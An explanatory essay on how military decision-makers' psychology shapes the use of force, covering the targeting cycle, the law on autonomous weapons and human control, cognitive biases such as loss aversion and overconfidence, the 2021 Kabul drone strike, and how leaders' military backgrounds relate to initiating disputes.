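# How the psychology of military decision-makers shapes the use of force, and what autonomous systems change

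## Who decides to use force, and where machines enter

Many people decide in turn how a state uses military force. Political leaders choose whether to fight, commanders set the aims and limits, staff officers and intelligence analysts find targets, and a pilot, gunner or drone operator fires. Psychologists and political scientists study how habits of mind, emotion, personality and group pressure push these people towards or away from force. For most of history, people made every judgement in this chain. Armed forces now use software to sift intelligence and propose targets, and some weapons select targets without anyone approving the strike.

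People have long asked what shapes human judgement at each point in the chain. A newer question is whether handing parts of the work to machines changes who judges, who answers for the result, and who can stop an attack that is going wrong.

### From the cabinet room to the strike

Suppose a border dispute between two states turns violent, and one state's air force bombs a warehouse where the other's army keeps rockets. The warehouse stands at the edge of a town.

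The head of government and a few ministers and advisers make the earliest decision, whether to fight at all. A state's decision to begin or widen an armed conflict is called the resort to force, and the law that applies to it is different from the law on how the state then fights. The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against one another, with explicit exceptions such as self-defence. International humanitarian law, whose core is the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, governs conduct during the conflict, whoever was in the right. A government can start a war unlawfully and then fight it lawfully, and the reverse also happens.

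In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), the international relations scholars Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could enter this political decision. The first is automated self-defence, where leaders have in effect delegated the choice beforehand. For example, a system might respond to a cyber attack by itself, or uncrewed submarines from two navies might react to each other until they are in a fight that neither government ordered. In the second, software forecasts what the adversary will do or recommends a response, and a person decides. AI already contributes indirectly by helping to collect and analyse the intelligence that leaders read. Erskine and Miller's claim that a more direct role is "imminent and inevitable" is a forecast, not a description of any government's practice.

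Once leaders have decided to fight, a military commander turns the political aim into military ones. In the example, one might be to end the rocket fire on the border towns within two weeks. The commander also issues rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom forces may shoot, and decides how much collateral damage to accept, meaning expected harm to civilians and civilian objects from an attack on a military target. Some forces have set a number for this, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike is expected to kill more civilians than that, a more senior officer has to approve it.

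From here the work follows a routine that militaries call the joint targeting cycle, "joint" because the army, navy and air force share it. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sets out its six phases and notes that staffs do not always take them in order. The first phase sets the commander's objectives. The second is target development, in which analysts gather evidence that the warehouse holds rockets, check it against other sources, and rank the building against other possible air force targets. Software can now do much of this. It combines satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications into one picture, picks out patterns of enemy movement faster than analysts can, and generates lists of proposed targets.

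Staff then work out which weapons would destroy the warehouse and what else each would damage, a phase known as capabilities analysis. Programs calculate blast radius, estimate casualties and compare simulated versions of the strike. Next, someone assigns the strike to a particular unit. Dorsey does not count this assignment phase among those where AI has spread most, though planning tools exist. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October that it had developed some for artillery (Outlook India, 2026).

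During mission execution, the pilot flies to the target, checks that the scene below still matches the briefing, and decides whether to release the bomb. Software has its widest range of possible roles at this stage. It may only steer, or it may track the target or recommend the shot, and in some weapons it chooses the target. Afterwards the staff assess the damage and decide whether to strike again, which sends them back to target development. Ukraine's ministry includes this damage assessment in the sequence it wants AI to speed up.

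### Three tests that a person has to apply

At several points in this cycle somebody must ask whether the attack is lawful, and international humanitarian law supplies three tests.

Distinction is the duty to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. A tank is easy to identify as a military target. A warehouse is harder, because it is a target only while it holds something like rockets, and its owner may have moved them out last night and gone back to storing grain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, gives a similar case in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike arrives.

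Proportionality applies to attacks on targets that have passed the first test. A commander may not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule concerns what the commander expects beforehand, so the outcome of a strike does not determine whether it was lawful. It also requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Suppose the staff expect six people in the houses next door to die. Software can produce that estimate, but whether destroying the rockets justifies six deaths is a judgement. A casualty cut-off cannot settle it, because a strike that falls below the number can still be excessive. Dorsey worries that commanders who receive a stream of precise estimates will substitute arithmetic for this judgement. The concern seems reasonable, though the cut-off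 shows that militaries were already counting in this way without AI.

Precautions in attack are the practical steps that hold attackers to the other two tests. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, such as a smaller bomb or a strike when nearby residents are at work. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend presupposes that someone is still watching and able to stop the attack.

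All three are duties of people. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, says that the law binds states, parties to conflict and individuals, not machines. When a machine is used in an attack, only the people who used it can break the rule on proportionality.

### Software that advises and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

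The data-processing tools used by Israel's armed forces are an example of decision support. According to the armed forces, the tools help analysts cross-reference intelligence, human analysts then identify the targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike. On that account, if the software wrongly flags a family home as a command post, three sets of people have a chance to notice. The Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is an example of an autonomous weapon. According to a New York Times investigation that Outlook India summarised, operators directed the drone towards the station and AI on board then selected the specific object to hit, apparently propane tanks. If the software chose wrongly, nobody had a chance to catch the mistake before the explosion.

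A person using a decision-support system can still catch its errors, though they may not, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to foresee its errors before launch. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), that person may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when or where.

The distinction also determines which systems diplomats discuss. Since 2013 the UN talks have covered only lethal autonomous weapons, leaving out decision-support systems as mere aids. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, consider this a mistake, because such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets and can leave the person with little to do but agree.

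A weapon can be flown remotely or use AI without being autonomous. A drone may navigate through radio jamming on its own but still need an operator to choose the target. Some autonomous weapons use no AI and rely on a sensor and a fixed description of what should trigger them.

The definition is harder to apply to borderline cases. The 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In September 2026 the Geneva experts agreed on a similar working description. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, their chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a system is judged by what it can do,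 whatever its designers built it for. The chair also distinguished cases by who picks the targets. If the staff send a weapon against one particular formation of tanks, they have determined the targets themselves. If they tell the weapon to look for tanks and it chooses which ones to hit, the weapon falls within the description, even though people wrote the specification.

### In, on and out of the loop

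Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the operator of one of the country's newer interceptor drones selects the incoming drone and gives the order, and the interceptor does the rest. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack without approval while a person supervises and can stop it. This is usually for defence against missile salvos, which may arrive faster than anyone can approve shots one by one. An older version of the US Department of Defense directive permitted supervised weapons for this purpose, to protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships, provided they did not select humans as targets. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is launched.

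These labels are handy, but there is good reason they are not agreed legal categories. They describe only the moment of firing, and control depends on much else. An operator in the loop who has ten seconds to approve a target from a blurred image may have very little control, while a crew that sends an out-of-the-loop weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea for one hour may have a great deal. The Geneva draft of 2025 treats such advance restrictions as a form of control in their own right, and lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A weapon can also change category in flight. If jamming cuts the radio link, the person on the loop is now out of it. The older US directive dealt with part of this problem by saying that if an uncrewed vehicle lost contact, its semi-autonomous weapon was not to select targets that no authorised operator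 had already selected.

Governments don't write their rules in these terms either. Before the US directive on autonomous weapons was revised in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in US defence policy, though many people believed the policy required one. The directive calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has since appeared in US targeting doctrine, where it describes what the armed forces may be leaving behind. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is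 always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements need not conflict, since the first concerns the future and the second the present, but how much the official's assurance covers depends on which decisions the Pentagon regards as critical.

The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about what the law already requires. One of the chair's 2025 questions to states, reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, was whether a person can exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, or must do so during selection and attack. The United States holds that existing law does not require "human control". In March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Russia accepts that control matters but wants each state to choose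 its form. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard. The experts' report affirms that compliance with the law requires both, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States weakened the report, and the cuts included references to predictability and explainability.

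In November 2026 the parties to the weapons convention under which these talks take place gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. They did not agree that it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In the meantime the three tests apply to every attack, and each state decides how much of the judging a person must do and how late in the process.

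## Cognitive biases in judging threats and the odds of success

A government considering force has to estimate what the other side intends and how a fight would go, and an officer ordering a strike has to estimate who is in the building. People get such estimates wrong for many reasons, including bad luck, but psychologists use the word bias only for errors that tend in one direction. A leader who overrates a rival's hostility nine times in ten is biased, while one who overrates it about as often as underrating it is only inaccurate.

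### How expectations filter the evidence

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, and that those beliefs largely determine what they notice. The effect is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous and when people are confident in their theory. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, in which participants briefly saw playing cards, some with the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red spade. Participants needed longer to recognise these cards and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. Once they had correctly identified one, they spotted others much faster.

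Jervis found the same thing in the German invasion of Norway in 1940. Britain and Norway had detected German ships moving towards Norway, but the attack still surprised them because they expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The first part of the route was the same for either purpose, so each report of the ships' course seemed to confirm this expectation, although it fitted an invasion equally well.

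He did not think this way of reading evidence was irrational. Nobody can interpret a report without some theory of what it is about, and a government that changed its view of a rival after every report that didn't fit it would have no stable view. But he thought people more often keep an established view for too long than give it up too soon.

Jervis also thought that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials consider it their job to be suspicious, and people who know they mean no harm find it hard to believe that anyone fears them. Leaders also see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is, because they see only the finished policy and know little of the quarrels and disobeyed orders behind it. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle the dispute there.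 Each government assumed its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's conduct was official policy.

Leaders tend to credit their own influence when a rival does something welcome, but they attribute threatening acts to the rival's motives and seldom ask whether it is reacting to them. Social psychologists call the general habit of explaining other people's conduct too much by their character and too little by their situation the fundamental attribution error. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes an early demonstration. Participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. The experimenters told some participants that the writers had chosen their side freely and others that the writers had had no choice. Both groups inferred the writers' real opinions from the essays, and the difference between the groups was small.

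In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon said that policymakers often attribute the other side's aggression to deep hostility but excuse their own as the result of being "pushed into a corner". A researcher who interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria found that they blamed an adversary's hostile acts on its nature but explained its friendly acts by circumstances. People who reason this way would take a rival's concession as evidence that pressure works, not that the rival has become less hostile.

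The last bias is the belief that one's own good intentions are obvious to others. In 1950 American-led forces in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the Chinese could not have had a shred of evidence that these forces threatened them. China had already warned that it would intervene, and it sent almost 800,000 troops.

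### Gambling to avoid a loss

Leaders also have to weigh what they might win against what they might lose. The best-known model of how people do this is prospect theory, which Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1979. In the standard economic model, a rational person compares final states, such as total wealth after a bet. In prospect theory, people compare each outcome with a reference point, often the present state of affairs, and see it as a gain or a loss. With figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value that a person puts on an outcome x is:

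v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The coefficient of 2.25 means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The exponent of 0.88 is less than 1, so the curve flattens as the stakes rise, and the second 50 units of loss hurt less than the first 50.

Suppose the border war from the earlier example has gone badly for the state that bombed the warehouse. Its enemy offers a settlement under which the state would lose 50 units of whatever it cares about. Its generals propose another offensive, with an even chance of winning everything back and an even chance of raising the loss to 105. The settlement has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. A loss of 105 has a value of about −135, so an even chance of it has a value of about −68. The offensive feels slightly less bad, so the leader orders it, although the average loss is 52.5 units, compared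 with 50 under the settlement.

The same curve makes people cautious when they are ahead. A leader offered a certain gain of 50 (value about 31) or an even chance of gaining 105 (value about 30) takes the certain gain, even though the gamble would gain 52.5 on average.

Under the formula, the leader in this example would refuse the offensive if the possible loss rose much above 110, so the curve alone can explain a gamble about a tenth worse than settling, but not a ruinous one. The example leaves out how people treat probabilities, which Kahneman and Renshon suspect matters more. People give extra weight to whatever is certain. Most would pay more to remove the last bullet from a revolver in Russian roulette than to go from four bullets to three, although each step cuts the risk of death equally. People especially dislike certain losses, and when offered a choice between losing $900 for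 certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000, a large majority gamble.

A government that is losing a war faces this kind of choice. Withdrawing means accepting a certain and immediate loss, while fighting on keeps some chance of avoiding it. Renshon saw this in the American debate over sending more troops to Iraq, in which withdrawal meant admitting defeat and reinforcement kept some sort of victory possible.

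Both sides in a conflict can see themselves as facing a loss, because people adjust their reference points quickly after a gain and slowly after a loss. In one experiment, participants who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while others, choosing between a mug and money, valued it at $3.50. Kahneman and Renshon apply this to territory. A state that captures a province soon regards it as its own, while the state that lost it still uses the old border as its reference point, and each will take risks to avoid what it sees as a loss. Loss aversion also makes a negotiated settlement harder to reach. If two states each offer to scrap 100 missiles, each gives more weight to losing its own missiles than to the other side's cut.

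A less psychological explanation for fighting on is that leaders who expect to lose office after a defeat may be no worse off personally if they continue. For them, continuing is a selfish but rational gamble. Kahneman and Renshon accept this, but point out that followers often support a lost cause too, even though they are likely to suffer for it.

### Why the hawk may sound more convincing

A hawkish bias is a common error of judgement that makes force look more attractive, or concession less attractive, than the facts warrant. Kahneman and Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had documented and noticed that nearly all of them seemed to be hawkish. They argue that when a leader hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, ordinary biases make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

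Their list of seven biases includes loss aversion, gambling to avoid losses, the attribution error and the belief that one's intentions are obvious. It also includes a group of positive illusions, in which people overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. In one survey, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. Negotiators with inflated expectations concede less and reach deadlock more often.

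Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because of who made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli government peace plan lower when they were told the Palestinians had written it.

Pseudo-certainty is the least familiar of these biases. Tversky and Kahneman showed it with a two-stage game in which players have a 75 per cent chance of going out with nothing in the first stage. Before the game begins, players choose whether they will get a certain $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45 if they reach the second stage. In this version, 74 per cent took the $30. When they described the same options in a single step, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent preferred the $45. In the two-stage version, people had ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain.

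Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in the Israeli debate of the 1970s over returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. Opponents rightly stressed that the Sinai would be invaluable if war came, but this addressed only part of the risk. The chance of losing a war is the chance that it breaks out multiplied by the chance of losing it if it does, and returning the land might make war less likely. Kahneman and Renshon add that decades of peace strongly suggest that the hawks were wrong, but this argument is weaker, because a good outcome does not show that the concession was the better bet at the time.

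Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* summarised their first article, from 2007, as arguing that all known biases favour hawks. Two years later they were more careful, writing that they had found "no deep reason" for the pattern and did not claim that it held without exception.

### Four biases in nuclear leaders

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (Rose McDermott, 2026) examines how four biases affect leaders who control nuclear weapons. It focuses mainly on personalist regimes, where one ruler faces few institutional checks and picks advisers for loyalty, so the ruler's errors pass more directly into policy. McDermott doubts that handing nuclear decisions to AI would help, because AI reproduces the errors in the human material it learns from.

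People are overconfident when they are surer of their judgments than their accuracy justifies. Overconfidence is common where forecasters get little feedback. Weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they soon learn whether it fell. A leader in a nuclear crisis has hardly any earlier cases to learn from, and finds it easier to think of reasons for being right than for being wrong. McDermott cites a wargame experiment that she and her colleagues ran in 2006, which Kahneman and Renshon describe in more detail. Players ranked themselves against the others, then ran fictional countries for six rounds in which they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They generally overrated their chances, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to have overrated theirs. The link between overrating one's chances and attacking without provocation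 was statistically significant only for men.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a much larger and more relevant survey, of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements they rated 90 per cent likely, 57 per cent were true. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. On a standard measure of accuracy, 68 per cent of them would have done better by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

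Friedman's officials also tended to overestimate the chance that the answer to a question was yes. He asked some of them a question and others its reverse, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but over 280 questions they added up to 110.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how much time and money one's own projects will take. When forecasting, people think through the steps of their plan and neglect how long similar projects took. In experiments by the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues, people underestimated how long they would need to finish their own tasks, but not how long other people would need to finish theirs. McDermott's military example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win in Ukraine in three days and is still fighting more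 than four years later.

The illusion of validity is the tendency to be more confident in a prediction than the facts support, because the facts make a good story or the person has formed a strong personal impression. Employers, for example, still trust job interviews despite ample evidence that interviews predict poorly. McDermott also cites a study by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which people rated a nuclear war that grew out of a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. The first cannot be more likely, since it is one case of the second, but it makes a better story. Plous designed the study to examine how an initial estimate influences later ones, so it supports the illusion of validity only indirectly.

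The prominence effect is the tendency of people who must justify a choice between competing values to favor the one that is easiest to defend. In war, that is usually the safety of their own citizens, and decision-makers then ignore harm to foreigners, however large it is. McDermott takes the idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic and describes no experiment for it. It is a plausible account of how governments talk about bombing, but McDermott gives less evidence for it than for the other three.

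### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these findings come from students and members of the public who answered questions about mugs, wagers and essays. Kahneman and Renshon say that the experiments behind their list of biases did not involve conflict. Some of the biases may not be universal. One study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese participants than among Canadians.

Friedman closes much of this gap for overconfidence. The officials he surveyed did about as badly as 775 people who took the same survey on an online marketplace for small tasks, and worse than the volunteers in a large forecasting tournament. But he measured quick answers to a questionnaire, whereas real assessments go through drafts and reviews. Researchers who scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman suggests that the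 organisation's checks may have overcorrected its staff's intuitions, though researchers disagree about whether groups generally correct their members.

Biases are also much easier to find in averages over many decisions than in a single one. If a general gives an attack a 70 per cent chance and it fails, the estimate may have been poor or the general may have been unlucky. Putin's expectation of a three-day war fits the planning fallacy, but a ruler whose subordinates were afraid to report bad news would have made the same forecast without that bias. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, argues that a historian has to establish both that a leader misperceived something and that the misperception helped to cause the war. Jervis warned against using the outcome to test whether a leader was biased. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi move into what he already believed about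 Hitler, much as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill turned out to be right.

Some biases favour caution. Most people refuse an even bet to lose $100 or win $200, and the prospect theory formula above gives that bet a negative value, about −12. A leader who is content with the present border and sees war as such a bet will stay at peace, even when the odds are good. Another who regards a lost province as rightfully the nation's own will see the same war as a way to escape a loss. The formula doesn't specify which reference point a leader uses, so the theory can predict boldness or caution only once that is known. Leaders can also be too optimistic about negotiations. In the 1930s many politicians excused Hitler's conduct as a reaction to Germany's treatment after the First World War, and they would have judged him better had they been somewhat more prone to the attribution error. Jervis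 adds that overrating hostility may be sensible for leaders who think that trusting an enemy would do far more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

These objections weaken the claim that psychology explains why particular wars began. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that people who judge threats are overconfident, which Friedman tested on such people.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

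On 29 August 2021, as American forces were evacuating Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US-based aid organisation, according to the ACLU, the American civil liberties group that represented the organisation.

Three days before the strike, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, described what followed in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of which conflicted. A recurring detail was that the Afghan branch of Islamic State would use a white Corolla. On the morning of the 29th, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that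 the Americans had linked to the group, and its occupants collected a bag.

Drones followed the car for eight hours. The men in it picked up passengers, unloaded bags and jugs at one building, and later loaded the boot with items that the strike team took for explosives. The team did not know that the building housed an office of the aid organisation. At about the time of the unloading, a report came in that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies. At 4:51 p.m. the car pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it two minutes later.

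McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", and the error is more instructive because it followed long surveillance. An observation should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Men who carry containers in and out of a car may be preparing an attack or delivering supplies, so hours of such footage should have changed the team's estimate very little. The team read it as confirmation, as the British and Norwegians had read the course of the German ships. The team also had to judge whether this car was the threat, the kind of question to which Friedman's officials said yes too readily.

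The process continued after the explosion, when people watching the footage saw a fireball larger than the missile should have caused and took it as proof that the car had held explosives. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part directly. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of his classified report, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias means favouring information that supports what one already believes. Said found no violation of the law of war, and concluded that the people involved had genuinely believed the car was a threat. He also found that a child was visible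 at the site two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. Two senior commanders then reviewed his findings and made no recommendations on accountability, according to Hadley's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says* (2021).

The difficulty of proving bias in a single case applies here too. Said had weeks to study footage that the team had to interpret within hours, and he knew the outcome. The team's starting suspicion was also reasonable, since militants fired rockets from the suspect compound the next day, according to McKenzie. But the finding concerns how much weight the team gave to evidence that fitted an innocent explanation equally well, and anyone in the room could have raised that at the time, without hindsight about who was in the car.

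Said recommended giving somebody that task. In remarks quoted in Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he imagined a person in the strike cell telling the others that the activity on the screen "could also be very benign". Jervis had recommended much the same to governments in 1968. He thought the objector would probably do better if they really believed the unpopular view and had a stake in it. That is hard to arrange in a strike cell when a car is three kilometres from the airport.

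Training is easier, but its results are mixed. Friedman had some of the officials he studied spend two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274, a clear improvement, but they would have scored 0.250 by answering "50 per cent" to every question. The attribution error seems harder to correct. Students who had learned about it kept making it, and in an experiment Renshon described, making people more aware of it made it worse.

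## Leaders' backgrounds, advisers and groups

The biases that Kahneman and Renshon listed affect most people, so they cannot explain why one leader fights where another would negotiate. Political scientists have looked for explanations in leaders' lives and personalities, their advisers, and how free leaders are to ignore advice.

### Leaders who served but never fought

Two old theories make opposite predictions about leaders who have served in the military. One is that service teaches people to see force as a normal way of solving political problems. The other, which the political scientist Samuel Huntington set out in 1957, is that officers want strong armies but rarely want wars.

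Horowitz and Stam (2012), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, thought that both views could be right about different people. They reasoned that service makes people comfortable with force and combat teaches them its consequences, so the most belligerent leaders should be those who served but never fought. They recorded the military careers of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders counted as having combat experience if they had deployed to a zone where the enemy might kill them. Horowitz and Stam then looked at which leaders initiated militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. This measure is broader than the use of force because it includes acts such as naval shows of strength.

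Their main model covers 10,683 observations, roughly one per country per year, and adjusts for factors such as national power, the leader's age and whether another state had recently challenged the country. A leader with no military service had about a 12 per cent chance of initiating a dispute in a given year, compared with 13 per cent for a leader with combat experience and 18 per cent for one who had served without seeing combat. Former rebels had a 17 per cent chance, compared with 11 per cent for other leaders. The percentages in Horowitz and Stam's 2014 article differ somewhat, but the main finding is the same.

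Rebels may stand out because most rebellions fail. Horowitz and Stam explained on a Cambridge University Press blog that someone who joins a rebellion is probably a gambler, and that a rebel who ends up in power has learned that the gamble paid off. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’*, Horowitz gives Kaiser Wilhelm II and Saddam Hussein as examples of leaders with military service but no combat experience. Jimmy Carter also served, in the US Navy, without seeing combat, but few people would group him with them. By the model's estimates, a leader with this background starts no dispute in more than four years out of five.

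In the unadjusted figures, however, leaders with combat experience initiated disputes in 21.5 per cent of their observations, compared with 24.1 per cent for those who had served without combat and 14 per cent for those who had never served. The gap between combat veterans and civilians almost disappeared once the model accounted for national power and the other conditions. It seems that combat veterans tended to lead states that got into more disputes anyway.

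### Countries choose their leaders

The main difficulty with all such research is that leaders do not come to power at random. A country that expects a war may pick someone with a military past, and the war will then look like the leader's doing.

Horowitz and Stam tried to avoid this problem by looking at leaders who took office through the normal procedure after their predecessor had died of natural causes, since such deaths are not timed to suit a coming war. This left 761 observations. Leaders who had served without combat still initiated more disputes than civilians did. Leaders with combat experience did too, though the evidence for them was weaker. A second test covered only countries that had been free of disputes for five years. There the estimated effects of the two backgrounds were almost equal, at 0.75 for service without combat and 0.67 for combat, where 0 means no effect. Horowitz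 and Stam suggest that in peaceful countries any leader with a military past makes disputes more likely. They may be right, but these tests give much stronger support to the claim that service matters than to the claim that combat cancels its effect.

A leader's natural death also doesn't randomise the successor's background. Some party or ruler chose the deputy, and people who join an army may already differ from those who don't. Horowitz and Stam reply that people enlist for many reasons, and that chance seems to have decided which soldiers saw combat in the one army where researchers have checked, during the 1948 war between India and Pakistan.

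### Beliefs about threats, and concern for reputation

Beliefs and personality are harder to measure than military service, and researchers who study them rely more on history. In a 2011 book on American interventions, the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argued that leaders come to office with settled beliefs about where threats come from. Some, like John F. Kennedy, think a country becomes dangerous because of how it is governed, and when they intervene they try to change its institutions. Others, like Dwight Eisenhower, care mainly about a country's foreign policy and are content to change that. Her theory therefore explains more about what kind of war a leader will fight than about how often. She bases it on close study of a few presidents, and the evidence is good to the extent that she can show they held these beliefs before the crises.

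The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo asked in a 2018 book why some leaders fight to protect their reputation for standing firm while others do not think it is worth a war. Her answer is a trait that psychologists call self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to how others will see it. She expects leaders who do this a lot to be more willing to use force to avoid looking weak, and she counts Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton among them. Jimmy Carter is her example of a leader who did it less. She combined surveys of the public, case studies and historians' ratings of presidents' personalities. The ratings are the weak point, because historians know which presidents used force and this may affect how they rate them.

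### What officers think about using force

Surveys of soldiers avoid some of these problems, since researchers can ask many people with different records the same questions. Horowitz and Stam review several, nearly all American. In a 1990 study of retired officers, those who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk than the others but stricter about when force was justified. In a survey that followed people who had left high school in 1965, those who had deployed to Vietnam were more sceptical of an active foreign policy than those who had served elsewhere. More recent research on veterans, reported in PsyPost's *The more combat experiences that veterans endure, the less hawkish their foreign policy positions are*, also found that those with more combat experience had less hawkish views. The researcher, Endicott, warned that "witnessing" combat in such data can mean either seeing it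 or hearing about it.

Horowitz and Stam reanalysed data on American crises in the early Cold War and found that senior officers, excluding field commanders, were no keener than civilian officials to go to war. Once a war had begun, officers were keener to escalate it. Another survey found that Americans with military experience saw China as a greater threat than other Americans did. Officers could hold all these attitudes because they want to avoid war but win quickly if it comes, or because the army wants civilians to fund its forces and so stresses the threats those forces would meet.

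Surveys cannot show whether officers are cautious by conviction or because caution is good for their careers. Sechser (2004), in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?*, raised the possibility that civilian oversight makes officers cautious, because civilians can punish them for a botched campaign. Without such oversight, officers may have good reasons to promote force. Militant groups are an extreme case. Researchers writing for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, found that groups whose leaders had combat experience had more than twice the predicted number of attacks in a year and more than three times the deaths. Formal military training among leaders was associated with fewer deaths. The findings on combat experience would be hard to explain if combat always taught restraint. More likely, its effect depends on the organisation in which a person fights and on who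 rises to the top of it.

### Whether advisers and groups correct the leader

Presidents and prime ministers seldom decide alone, but Saunders doubts that good advisers can catch all of a leader's errors. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), she argued that a seasoned team cannot replace an experienced leader, who knows which questions to ask and whose advisers prepare better because they expect those questions. She compared the American decisions for war with Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Several of the same people advised both times, but George H. W. Bush had far more foreign policy experience than his son. The comparison is clever, but the two wars also had different aims, since driving Iraq out of Kuwait was a more limited task than replacing its government.

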